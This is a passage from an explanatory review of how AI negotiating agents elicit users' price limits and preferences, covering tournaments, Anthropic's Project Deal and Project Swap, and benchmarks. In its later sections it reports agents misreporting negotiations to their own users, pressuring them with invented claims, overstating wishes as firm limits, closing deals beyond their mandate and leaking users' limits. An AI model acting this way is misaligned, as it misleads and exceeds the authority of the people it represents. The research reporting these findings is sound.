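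| Agent | Average utility | Penalty for questions | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AhBuNe Agent | 0.6623 | 0.0070 | 0.6554 |
| Hamming Agent | 0.6484 | 0 | 0.6484 |
| Shine Agent | 0.6591 | 0.0187 | 0.6404 |
| AgentKT | 0.6640 | 0.0304 | 0.6336 |
| ANGELparty | 0.6096 | 0 | 0.6096 |

AgentKT reached the best deals but finished fourth because it had the largest score deduction for asking questions, while an agent that asked nothing came second. The finalists also used different bargaining strategies, so the scores do not isolate the effect of asking.

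*Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League* (Ninagawa, Mohammad and Greenwald, 2021) describes the questions AgentKT asks. The agent takes the user's best possible deal and changes one term at a time to its worst level, much like swing weighting in reverse. For the bicycle, it would start with $300, pickup today and the seat kept, then ask the user to rank three variants, one at $120, one with pickup in two weeks and one with the seat included. The lowest-ranked deal shows which term matters most. AgentKT then asks about three deals it is likely to propose. Ninagawa and colleagues did not calculate the value of these questions, because that would have required knowing the opponent's strategy, and they acknowledge that the choice of three was arbitrary.

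AhBuNe Agent asked most, perhaps all, of its questions in the last 2% of the negotiation. It could also ask earlier if it knew the order of too few deals, but the rankings in the tournament were already long enough by its designers' formula. Near the deadline, it picked the offers in which the opponent had conceded most and asked where they stood in its user's ranking, so these questions were about deals the opponent had already shown it would accept.

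### Asking before the talks or during them

The bicycle example shows why late questions can be efficient. Suppose again that the user's limit is between $120 and $180, and that one buyer will make a single final offer between $100 and $300. An agent that asks nothing and uses $150 as the limit earns the user, on average, only 75 cents less than an agent that knows the limit. Even a perfect interview before the offer arrives is therefore worth no more than 75 cents.

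An agent that waits for the offer can gain the same 75 cents with at most one yes-or-no question. It needs to ask only if the offer is between $120 and $180, which happens 30% of the time. If each question bothers the user as much as losing $1, the agent should skip the interview beforehand and ask only when the offer is between roughly $131 and $169.

Asking early has other advantages. An agent can use the same answer with ten buyers, and it needs some idea of the user's limit to choose its own offers. Magra and colleagues also give the example of energy trading between households, which can happen too fast for a person to take part. The arithmetic therefore supports asking about terms and a rough range before the talks, and asking about exact prices only when an offer makes them relevant.

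Software can also combine asking the user questions with making offers. Leahu, Kaisers and Baarslag treat the two as alternating moves in one decision process. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), agents with a user present had instructions to ask about priorities before committing to a deal.

These models assume that a question's only drawback is that it bothers the user. But a question about a live offer also shows the user the buyer's price, and the anchoring experiments suggest that this could change the answer. Asking before the buyer makes an offer avoids this, but the question is then more hypothetical.

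### When the question moves the limit

The models can handle random mistakes in the user's answers because they assume the answers reflect a fixed utility function. *Value of risk information in negotiations with evolving preferences* (2019) notes that traditional negotiation models treat preferences as static, although preferences may change before, during or after the talks. Bagga and colleagues also acknowledge that people may not have an explicit utility function.

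Suppose that asking "Would you take $155?" makes the owner think about losing the bicycle and raises their limit by $10, whatever it was before. The owner now says yes only if the original limit was below $145. The value of the question depends on which limit the agent uses to judge the sale:

| Limit used to judge the sale | Average gain, accepting without asking | Average gain, asking first | Value of the question |
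|---|---|---|---|
| The limit before the question | $5.00 | $9.38 | $4.38 |
| The limit after the question | −$5.00 | $5.21 | $10.21 |
| The original limit if the agent does not ask, the new one if it does | $5.00 | $5.21 | $0.21 |

The value-of-information formula, like the equation that defines the limit, treats the limit as fixed, so it can't be used to determine which row is right. Asking again doesn't help, because an owner whose limit has risen will keep giving the same answer, and the agent will become more certain of a limit that its own question helped create.

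A more realistic model could treat each answer as the sum of a limit, a shift caused by the wording and a random error. One user's answers would not be enough to separate the limit from the shift. An owner who refuses $155 might have had a limit of $160 all along, or the question might have raised it from $150. A company with many users could randomly assign each user one of two wordings and compare the average answers, but this would not show which wording, if either, left the limit unchanged. As with anchoring, adjusting for the average shift also would not reliably correct one person's answer.

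Even without such a model, an agent can avoid questions of little value. In Baarslag and Gerding's model, if asking about a deal is free, the agent should ask whenever the deal might be better than the best one it knows. That advice fails if asking can change the user's preferences. When the buyer has offered $175, asking the owner about it is worth 21 cents if the owner's limit stays fixed. If the question raises the limit by $10, some owners will refuse a sale they would originally have welcomed. Asking then costs owners about 63 cents on average, judged by their original limits, even if they don't mind being asked.

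## Experiments in which people brief AI agents

Researchers mostly tested those question-asking programs on simulated users. A real owner is more likely to type "Sell my bike, I'd like about $200, no time-wasters" and leave the rest to a language model. In recent experiments, people briefed such agents through written instructions, example choices or an interview, and researchers measured how well the agents acted for them.

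### The same car and different instructions

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would bargain over a 2020 Toyota Camry. If there was no deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. These were the seller's and the buyer's limits, so each deal divided a gain of $4,000.

Each participant wrote one "strategic playbook" for selling and another for buying, and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting the playbooks. The agents then bargained with other participants' agents over several rounds. Each participant's bonus was the average of their gains as seller and buyer, divided by 1,000. Someone whose agents sold for $20,500 and bought for $20,000 would earn a $2.25 bonus.

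This design removes the problem of unknown preferences, because everyone had the same goal and only money counted. Differences between the prompts' texts still explained 63% of the variation in results, so most of it did not come from a language model responding differently to the same prompt. Participants' measured characteristics explained about 17%. In notes on a talk by Imas, also titled *Agentic Interactions*, Bronevetsky (2026) attributes 73% of the variation to individuals. These shares overlap, because the agents had no information about the participants beyond what the prompts conveyed.

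According to Bronevetsky, people who bargained over the car themselves most often reached an even split. The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports "if anything, greater dispersion" when agents did the bargaining, so delegating to similar software did not make the results more alike. The abstract calls the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency".

Two bicycle owners with the same $165 limit could therefore get different prices because one wrote "start high and come down slowly" and the other wrote "be reasonable". Asking them more carefully about their limits would not remove the difference. A developer could reduce it by giving the agent a sound bargaining method, so that owners only have to say what they want.

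People's own ideas about bargaining can also mislead an agent. In the competition behind *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), participants wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents. Many expected a ruthless agent to do best, but MIT Sloan reports that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse than warm ones. This finding need not conflict with the success of high opening prices in the experiments by Bergemann and colleagues, because an agent can be polite while asking for a high price such as $260.

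The effect of giving only a minimum or maximum price in a prompt is less clear. Bronevetsky's notes list such prompts as bad, and prompts that describe a strategy and overall goals as good. This is probably advice given to participants rather than a result, because Imas and colleagues showed them examples of good and bad prompts before they wrote their own. The examples may also have discouraged people from writing only price limits, which would make the experiment a poor test of such prompts. For the car, "don't sell below $18,000" states the seller's limit exactly, but leaves the model to decide how to bargain over the other $4,000.

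Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which agents traded books for the company's employees, found that the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. In their car experiment, Imas and colleagues found little difference between models, possibly because their prompts came from many people and so probably differed more than the instructions in *Project Swap*, which Anthropic's researchers varied themselves.

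### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

The car experiment gave everyone a goal and tested how well they could instruct an agent to pursue it. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested whether people could tell an agent what they themselves wanted. The 267 participants, all US adults, first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and could still see their earlier choices as they wrote. Finally, they made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with the agents' predictions.

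One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, received a participant's first 13 choices, and another received only the written prompt. Participants had reason to take both tasks seriously because their bonus could depend on a lottery that one of the agents had chosen.

| What the agent received | Later choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
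| The participant's written prompt | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between choices and prompts was statistically significant but small, less than half a choice in 13. It looks larger when compared with how much each improved on the 65% that an agent could reach without knowing anything about the participant. The prompt added six percentage points and the choices added nine. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same choices, predicted 75%, so Claude missed little that the model captured.

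Two hard choices, between lotteries with closer average payouts or more possible prizes, predicted as well as the whole prompt. In easy choices, one lottery was clearly better or had a much higher average payout, so most people would answer alike and the agent learned little about any one of them. For the bicycle, the student's two offers would make a suitably hard choice.

Six of the 13 choices, which Ellis and Huang call "behavioral", tested for a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais made famous in 1953. Let *M* be a moderate prize, *H* a larger one and *u* the value a person places on each, with winning nothing worth zero. Standard theory values a lottery by multiplying the value of each prize by its probability. Someone who prefers *M* for certain to an 80% chance of *H* must then satisfy

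u(M) > 0.8 × u(H), and therefore 0.25 × u(M) > 0.2 × u(H)

The same person should prefer a 25% chance of *M* to a 20% chance of *H*, but many people switch to *H*. Three quarters of the participants showed this or a related inconsistency at least once. Each inconsistency lowered the accuracy of the agent with the prompt by about 4.1 percentage points and that of the agent with the choices by about 2.6. Among participants who showed no inconsistencies, the agent with the choices was not significantly more accurate than the agent with the prompt. Ellis and Huang suggest that preferences with more dimensions are harder to put into words, while a choice reflects all the dimensions at once.

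Choices led to more accurate predictions for 46% of participants and the prompt for 28%, while the two tied for the rest. When participants had to give an agent either their choices or their prompt, 56% of those for whom one was more accurate picked it, which is not significantly better than chance. Most picked the one they expected to do better, so the problem was that they were mistaken about which was more accurate.

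An agent should therefore not assume that a description is accurate because the user prefers to write one. It could ask for a description and two or three hard choices, then let the user settle any conflict between them, because models resolve such conflicts differently. When Ellis and Huang gave an agent a description and choices that pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the description 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. An owner who writes "no strangers at the house" but chooses a stranger's offer of $205 over a colleague's $185 could get a different sale from each model.

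### Lacking the words or lacking the preference

Claude's descriptions help explain why the prompts did worse. Claude wrote each description from a participant's 13 choices, with the same writing instructions the participant had received. An agent that used the descriptions did significantly better than one that used people's own prompts, and about as well as one that had the choices. Written text can therefore hold nearly all the useful information in the choices, but people often left some of it out of their prompts.

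Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters and participants' averaged 239. "Highest" and "chance" were five times as common in the participants' descriptions, while "expected" and "value" were seven times as common in Claude's. A person might write "go for the highest chance of winning", which doesn't tell an agent what to do when a slightly smaller chance comes with a much bigger prize. The length and quality of a description probably both matter. GPT-5.4's own descriptions did no better than the participants', but its predictions improved when it used Claude's descriptions.

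Ellis and Huang conclude that the gap exists largely because people have difficulty putting their preferences into text. Their results suggest that participants had some preferences to describe, because their first 13 choices between lotteries helped predict the next 13, which could not have happened if they had chosen at random. But Claude wrote its descriptions after seeing people's choices, so it may have described patterns they had never noticed. Participants may even have formed those patterns during the first few choices, as people in the noise experiments seem to have formed a price and then stayed consistent with it.

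The agents still missed about 30% of the hard and behavioural choices. The participants may have had no settled preferences about those choices, or they may have had preferences that the agents failed to find. Asking participants to make some of the choices twice would help separate the two explanations, since no agent could reliably predict a choice that the person would make differently ten minutes later.

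The test also favored choices, because the researchers measured success by how well they could predict further choices. Preference reversals are a reason to expect that the result would have been different if participants had priced each new lottery instead.

An agent could combine the two methods by asking the owner to make a few choices, writing down the preference those choices suggest, and letting the owner correct it: "You seem willing to give up about $15 to avoid having a buyer come to the house. Is that right?" The owner would not have to put this preference into words, and could still object to a conclusion drawn from a careless answer.

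### What lotteries leave out

A lottery is much simpler than a sale, because the person is told every prize and probability and nobody responds to their choice. In a bicycle sale, the owner has to weigh money against waiting or having a stranger come to the door, often without knowing how long the wait will be. An agent that can predict which of two lotteries someone prefers also still lacks an opening price and a plan for conceding, both of which mattered so much in the car experiment.

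Counting correct predictions also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose one agent wrongly predicts two choices between offers that the owner values within $2 of each other, and another makes a single mistake that costs the owner $60. The second agent makes fewer mistakes but loses the owner more money. Ellis and Huang's three-point advantage for choices could be worth a lot or almost nothing in a real sale, depending on which choices the agents got wrong.

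Some of these differences probably favour choices even more. A sale can involve many terms, and someone who struggles to describe their attitude to risk may find it harder still to explain how they weigh price, pickup and the child seat against each other. But with more terms, two or three choices cover less of what matters. Participants also chose between lotteries that might really pay out, whereas an agent would usually have to invent the offers it asks an owner to compare.

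### Broad priorities and specific complaints

People do not always favour the qualities they call important. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses data from 1,396 people and 29,347 answers from 21 language models in PRISM, a public dataset. Participants rated how important it was for an AI to be, for example, factual, creative or safe, then held several conversations and rated the answers.

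For each priority, the researchers calculated a related feature of the text. People who gave a priority more weight did not give higher ratings to answers that scored better on that feature. They did favour answers from models that other participants saw as strong on the priority, so part of the mismatch may come from how the researchers measured each priority in the text. Features that were not in the survey, such as length, formatting and refusal phrases, were at least as strongly linked to ratings as the features chosen to match people's priorities.

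People's specific feedback predicted how much weight they gave length in later ratings, but their general priorities did not. Those who had asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight than others did, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more.

The survey did not ask people to trade one quality against another, and neither do the plain importance ratings in decision-analysis interviews. The average ratings for helpfulness, factuality and fluency all fell between 86 and 90 out of 100. An owner who complains, "The last buyer messaged me for four days and never came," tells an agent more than one who rates price, safety and convenience nine out of ten each.

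Even so, personal information improved predictions in the PRISM data very little. On choices left out of the analysis, the largest gain was 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 from a better model of what people in general liked. Participants had a median of only six conversations, which, unlike the lotteries, were not designed to reveal individual differences. This suggests that a negotiating agent should start from what most sellers want and use its few questions on terms where sellers are likely to differ.

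### Letting the model ask the questions

A language model can interview the user instead of waiting for a good prompt. Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues introduced a version of this in 2023, called *generative active task elicitation*. The model writes its own questions, or invents borderline cases for the person to judge, and uses the answers to work out how to do the task. It can ask an owner who mentions a child seat whether the seat is part of the sale, unlike the programs that choose from a fixed list of deals.

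AI companies have since used interviews to brief trading agents. In Anthropic's Project Deal, for example, Claude asked employees what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. In Project Swap, each participant chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and separately ranked 10 books. Their agent's ranking matched their own on 61% of pairs, where guessing would match about half. Anthropic considered this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but found that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their users, and less because they traded badly.

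Interviewers can also ask people about a decision they have already made. In an exchange printed in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), the AI asked someone who had replaced a window how they first noticed the damage, how they found contractors and what mattered most when they compared quotes. A bicycle's owner could answer similar questions about the last thing they sold. The answers would describe real buyers and real inconvenience, although memory can be selective.

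In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), a large majority of respondents said the AI interview captured their views much better than a standard survey did. Many would still prefer the survey next time, though those who had chosen to speak instead of type strongly preferred the interview. An agent that needs only a price range and two trade-offs may do best with a short form and one or two follow-up questions.

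An AI interviewer might also change the answers, because any price it mentions could act as an anchor. *PRISM-X* (2026) shows one careful way to ask for a price. Participants chatted with four AI assistants and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The rules were like those of BDM, except that the price was the provider's cost. The instructions explained why it was best to answer truthfully and included questions to check that participants understood.

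PRISM-X used these bids to compare assistants, not ways of asking. To learn how much an AI interviewer changes owners' limits, researchers could have the same model interview owners of similar goods, randomly assigning them to hear a price first or to be asked for their own range first. The difference between the two groups' limits would measure the effect of the opening. Agents could then negotiate for the owners to show how much that effect changed the final price.

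The closest evidence on an AI's influence comes from research judgments. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference analyse data with an AI agent. The practitioners did not know that, on each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would argue for. They followed the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half later rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices.

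An interviewer that only asks questions should influence people less than an agent making the best case for one side. But agents often do both, for example by saying that $165 seems fair for a used bicycle and then asking whether the owner agrees. If owners respond as the practitioners did, many will say yes and remember $165 as their own idea. Asking them later whether the agent influenced them would not reliably reveal that it had.

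### Advice, feedback or full delegation

An agent also has to decide how often to consult the user once bargaining begins. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of AI help on 243 people, who traded coloured chips in groups of three. An *adviser* recommended each move before the person decided, a *coach* commented on a move the person had drafted, and a *delegate* moved without asking. Each participant played one game with each kind of help and could ignore it on any turn.

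When asked which they would use again, 44% of participants chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, and the rest wanted no AI. The delegate seemed to produce the best results. Groups without AI in an earlier experiment had achieved about 54% of the possible gains, and access to the delegate raised this by an estimated 8 percentage points, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. They found no clear gain from the adviser or the coach.

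Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's apparent advantage to a "human filter". People changed 29% of the proposals they requested from the adviser, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 31% revised an offer after hearing from the coach, and 96% of decisions to accept or refuse stayed the same. Time pressure may have contributed, because each turn lasted 60 seconds and the AI took more than 10 seconds to respond.

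The game could measure how much money such changes lost, but not all of their possible benefits. The researchers assigned each chip a value, so players had no private wishes that the AI had failed to learn, and overriding good advice only lost them money. In a sale, overriding the agent can also show it that its mandate was incomplete. For example, a bicycle's owner might reject the agent's recommendation to take $190 because the buyer wants to come at 11 at night, an issue nobody had thought to mention in the interview.

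Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent acts on its own but gives the user some time to veto each move. For the bicycle, the agent could write, "I'll accept $185 at 6 p.m. unless you tell me not to." The owner would not have to approve every step. But an owner who would have answered "no" to "Shall I accept $185?" might let the deadline pass, and the agent would then count silence as agreement to a price the owner never chose.

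## Trials with real goods and tests with simulated users

In Project Deal, a trial that Anthropic ran in December 2025 and published in April 2026, agents bought and sold real belongings after one short interview with each user, without asking anything further. Unlike an owner given a veto deadline, these users had no chance to object. Anthropic does not recommend this arrangement outside an experiment, but the trial is useful here because everything the agents knew about their users came from the interview.

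### One interview and 186 deals

The 69 participants worked in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about their goods, their prices and how they wanted their agent to bargain, and the answers went into the agent's instructions. Each participant received $100 to spend. The agents listed more than 500 items on Slack, the company's messaging system, where they made offers and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in all. The owners later handed over the goods.

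Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once using the same interviews, but only one version's deals counted. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Opus sold a folding bicycle that needed repairs for $65 in one version, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another. The owner had given only one interview, so the $27 difference came from how the agents negotiated.

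Because the interviews were open-ended, participants could mention things that a form for listing prices would have missed. One said that the other traders were colleagues, so it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". This person might not want an extra $5 if the agent had to haggle with a colleague to get it.

### Did the interview price carry through to the sale?

Other participants asked their agents to bargain aggressively. The sellers among them sold their items for about $6 more than other sellers did, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for asking prices, the researchers estimated that the aggressive instructions added about $1, which could easily be chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less either. Instructions mattered more in the car experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra, and Anthropic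 acknowledges the tension between the two results.

This result is consistent with the interview price affecting the sale price. An agent that is told "$75" can list the bicycle at $75 and come down from there, while an agent that is told "$50" starts lower. Each extra dollar in the interview corresponded to about 23 cents on the sale price (a $6 difference in sale price divided by a $26 difference in interview price).

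But the sellers who asked for more may have owned better things. A good bicycle has a higher asking price than a broken one and also sells for more, regardless of how the interviewer asks about it. Items sold for about $20 on average, so a $26 difference in asking prices probably reflects both expensive goods and optimism. The sellers also chose their own bargaining style, which Claude classified afterwards from the transcripts, so those who wanted hard bargaining may have differed from the rest in other ways.

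An experiment would have to vary the asking price for the same item to show that the price itself matters. The parallel markets varied the model for the same item, so the folding bicycle allows a fair comparison between Opus and Haiku, but they did not vary the asking price in this way.

### What the users noticed

For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average than a seller with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12.

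Participants seemed not to notice the difference between the models. In the two mixed markets, 28 of them were represented by Opus once and Haiku once. They saw both sets of deals without knowing which model had made them, and 17 preferred Opus's deals while 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce. They also rated individual deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them. With only 28 people, the comparison could have missed a moderate preference for Opus. Still, these participants could compare the two results, which a user who sells one bicycle through one agent can't do.

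If people don't notice that their agent is weaker, they probably won't notice a badly worded interview question either. An owner who carelessly answered "$200, I guess" may conclude that nobody wanted the bicycle, when the agent turned down $190 because of that answer. So a company that runs such agents can't rely on complaints to find out which of its questions work badly.

When participants met to exchange their goods, one found that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste very well but didn't know he had the board. It would have avoided the mistake by asking whether he already owned one or by asking him to approve the purchase, but not by talking with him longer about his taste.

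### Five minutes about books

Project Swap, which Anthropic published in September 2026, was a more controlled sequel in six of the company's offices. Each participant brought a book to give away, and their agent tried to swap it for one they would enjoy reading over the summer. After a five-minute chat with the user, the average agent put about 27 of 45 pairs of books (61%) in the same order as its user, compared with 22 or 23 for random guessing.

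Random guessing may be too low a standard, though. In Ellis and Huang's experiment with lotteries, an agent that knew nothing about a participant predicted 65% of that person's choices between two options. An agent that always ranked widely loved books first might also beat 50%, so some of the 11 extra percentage points may not come from the chat. Every error also counts equally in the 61% figure, although confusing someone's first choice with their tenth could leave them with a book they never open.

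Anthropic found that missing information hurt the market more than poor trading did. This is the most direct evidence from real users that a company should improve the questions its agent asks before it improves the agent's bargaining tactics. If an agent wrongly believes its user loves thrillers, better bargaining only makes it more likely to get the user a thriller.

The questions in Project Swap, however, were about taste. Someone who swaps one book for another never has to name a lowest price. People may find it much easier to talk about what they like to read than to say what a bicycle they own is worth to them. The trial supports asking people more about what they want, but it doesn't support any particular way of asking for a limit.

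### When the user stays in the conversation

An agent could keep consulting its user instead of relying on one interview. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, published in October 2026, tested this with PRESENT, a system that runs the same negotiation with and without a user. It covers seven games, including a bicycle sale in which the seller would take as little as $650 and the buyer would pay up to $750. The researchers compared the two conditions in 11,200 runs with eight models.

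Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user. In runs without a simulated user, the agent received the user's preferences in its instructions. Otherwise, the agent had to ask about them. It could consult the user before and during the talks, and it needed the user's consent to close a deal. In a further condition, the user spoke freely only before the talks. In another, the user answered everything with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you".

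| User's part in the negotiation | Change in payout compared with no user | Runs in which the agent misled or pressured its user |
|---|---|---|
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |
| Gives guidance only before the talks | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Answers only with stock phrases | −0.3% | 8.6% |

The agents without a user already had the user's exact preferences, so the 7.0% does not measure the value of a good opening interview. In a follow-up on some of the models and games, agents given both the preferences and a user gained 24.2%, about the same as the 24.0% for agents that had to ask for them.

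The simulated user seems to have helped mainly by giving good bargaining advice. In a game about dividing camping supplies, it told its agent to open by claiming all three packages of firewood and two of food, and to give up water first if it had to concede. Agents with a user also held out longer than those without one, making 5.0 offers on average instead of 2.9. An owner who types "$200, I guess" gives no such advice, so the agent would have to supply the strategy itself. The study provides little evidence of how much the interview would add in that case.

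The gains also varied between games and were largest in two games about a single sum of money, at 35.8% and 25.9%. In the bicycle sale the gain was 12.4%, or $12 at most, because the two limits were only $100 apart. In two games where both sides could gain by trading items they valued differently, having a user made no significant difference. Knowing the user's trade-offs should matter most in those games, but the agents without a user already knew the exact value of every item. A real owner who has not yet mentioned the child seat would have more to tell the agent.

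### A wish presented as a firm limit

Agents with a user were also more likely to tell the other side that the user insisted on something the user would merely like. This *preference hardening* happened in 17.4% of runs with a user and 2.9% of runs without one. In one run, the simulated user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned the agent not to invent a stricter one, but the agent then told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable".

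Suppose the bicycle's owner says, "$220 would be great, but I'm flexible," and the agent writes to the student, "The price is $220, and that's final." A student who can pay only $210 may give up, even though the owner would have taken $165. If the student stays and the agent later accepts $200, the sale goes through, but the agent has shown that it will go below a price it called final.

An agent can make the same mistake by misunderstanding the owner, and asking separately about the target and the limit helps prevent that. In the run above, however, the user had clearly distinguished the two and the agent ignored the distinction. The researchers did not count preference hardening as misconduct, because human negotiators also use it as a tactic. Its correlation with better payouts was only 0.08. An owner may still not want their agent to bluff in their name, especially with a neighbour or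 a colleague, so the agent should do so only if the mandate permits it.

### False reports to the user

Agents also gave their own users false or incomplete accounts of the negotiations in 13.0% of runs. The rate was 46.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Another language model identified these cases, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of a researcher who read 20 of the negotiations.

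In one run, a user told the agent to counter at $42 and to accept $43 only if the other side refused. The agent accepted $43 without countering, then told the user that the other side had "held firm". In another, an agent pushed its user to accept a deal by saying that the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so.

An agent's false reports can distort the owner's limit as well as the deal, because the owner learns about the buyer through the agent. If the agent falsely reports that the buyer refused, the owner may lower the limit from $165 to $150, believing the refusal was real. The agent would then record $150 as the owner's considered view.

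Showing the user the exact offer catches some of these errors. In a game about dividing books, hats and a ball, one agent told its user that the offer included two hats and the ball, when it included only the hats. The request for final approval showed the actual terms, and the user refused. But exact terms would not have exposed the false story about the counteroffer, because the price of $43 was correct. Agents also did not become more honest when the user could read the whole negotiation. In the follow-up, they misled or pressured users in 13.9% of runs when the user could read it, compared with 13.4% when the user could not.

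### Accept alone, ask first or refuse

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested a mandate with two thresholds, much like a price range from the owner, that determine when the agent consults its user. For the bicycle, the agent might sell on its own for $190 or more, ask first about offers below $190, and refuse anything below the user's limit of $165.

Liu's test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, contains 1,764 scenarios, including refund disputes, hospital bills and private sales. Both the user and the other side follow fixed rules. To succeed, an agent must reach a deal within the mandate if one is possible, walk away if none is, respect the thresholds and keep the user's secrets. A rule-based program, written with some inside knowledge of the scenarios, succeeded in 92% of cases. The success rates of 17 open-weight models, none of them among the strongest now available, ranged from 6% to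 75%.

Agents accepted an offer they were supposed to ask the user about first, or shared a protected document without permission, in 2% to 23% of cases, depending on the model. A developer can prevent most of these failures without improving the model. Liu added ordinary code to check one model's binding actions, which eliminated nearly all the unauthorised agreements.

In 30% of the situations, the user tightened the limit after the talks had begun. Of the agreements that followed, 13% satisfied only the old limit, as if the owner had raised the minimum from $165 to $180 on Tuesday and the agent had accepted $170 on Wednesday. Code that compares each deal with the latest limit should catch this too, provided the agent records the change. But the simulated user only became more demanding. An agent may find it harder to respond when a tired owner suddenly lowers the minimum, because the owner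 may have changed their mind or may just be giving in for the moment.

### What it costs to reveal the limit

All but one of the 17 models revealed their user's limit more often than they broke it. Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B, for example, accepted a deal below the limit in 3% of cases but told the other side the limit in 80%. In one billing dispute, an agent asked for a $165 credit but added that its client would file a complaint unless the two sides agreed on at least $145, and they settled at $145.

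Liu measured the cost of such a disclosure as a share of what the user could have gained. If *r* is the user's limit, *v* the value of the deal and *v\** the best value an agent could have reached without breaking any rules, then

surplus = (v − r) / (v\* − r)

The rule-based program averaged a surplus of 0.70. When Liu added one sentence that revealed the limit and changed nothing else in the program, the surplus fell to 0.00. If the bicycle's limit is $165 and the best attainable price is $215, these surpluses correspond to sale prices of $200 and $165.

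The fall was this steep because Liu programmed the other side to offer exactly the limit once it was revealed, and then refuse to move. In tests with two small language models, revealing the limit reduced the surplus by about 0.3 in negotiations that ended in a deal whether or not it was revealed. For the bicycle, that would be about $15. Real opponents may take even less advantage of a revealed limit, and Liu notes that language models often fail to exploit one. In Project Deal, for example, the agent that bought the folding bicycle for $65 had announced in its first message that it had up to $100 to spend, yet the seller's agent asked for only $75. Users can't count on this continuing as models become better bargainers.

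A thorough interview gives an agent more information that it could reveal to the other side. Knowing that the owner is moving on Friday and has no other buyer helps the agent determine the limit, but a buyer could use those facts too. In Liu's scenarios, the other side gives up at most half of the available gain once it learns of a deadline, a weak alternative or the user's eagerness. For the bicycle, that would cap the price at $190 instead of $215. The accept-alone threshold also needs to stay private, because a buyer who knows that the agent can sell for $190 without asking the owner has little reason to offer more.

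Preventing disclosure is harder than preventing unauthorised deals. On the one model Liu used to test remedies, a written checklist of the agent's duties made no significant difference to the agent's overall success. The code that blocked unauthorised agreements did not help with disclosure, because it did not check the agent's messages. Stricter instructions from another benchmark reduced violations but also cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%.

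Another approach would be to withhold the limit from the model that writes to buyers. A separate program could store the limit, calculate each asking price and instruct the model to accept or reject each offer. If a buyer asked "What's the lowest you'll take?", the model could reply but would not have the limit to reveal. A patient buyer might still estimate the limit from the pattern of concessions, and Liu did not measure this kind of leak.

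### Simulated users who already know what they want

Both sets of simulations assume that the user has a limit before the agent asks. In SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the simulated user approves every offer at or above the limit. If the limit is $165, asking about an offer of $170 gives the agent permission but no information, because it already knows the answer will be yes. A real owner might want an ask-first range because they don't know what they would say. Even after naming $165 as their minimum, they might refuse $170 from a stranger who can only come at midnight, or take $160 from someone at the door with cash.

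PRESENT rules out constructed preferences even more explicitly. The researchers chose GPT-5.6 Terra to play the user partly because it closely followed the preferences they assigned. Its instructions included "Do not invent preferences", but many people in the noise experiments seem to have invented theirs. If the question "Would you take $180?" had raised the simulated user's limit, the researchers would have had to treat the change as a fault in the simulation. The study can therefore show how agents handle a limit they have learned, but not how their questions might change it.

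Project Deal and Project Swap had real participants, some of whom may well have formed their prices or preferences while Claude interviewed them. But neither trial randomly varied how Claude asked its questions. Random assignment is practical in this kind of research. For example, Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) summarises a study in which a coin flip determined which option an agent recommended to an analyst.

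Project Deal's parallel markets could be used to compare ways of asking sellers for their limits. Claude would ask each seller for a minimum price in two ways, with an open question and by narrowing down a range, and a coin flip would decide which came first. The same goods would then go on sale in two markets, one using the minimums from the open question and the other using those from the range.

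## Arguments about which limit should count when the question helped to create it

Suppose sellers are asked for their minimum prices in two different ways, and the same goods are then sold under each set of minimums. The results would show which question leads to higher earnings, but not which minimum an agent should follow when the two differ and the seller meant both.

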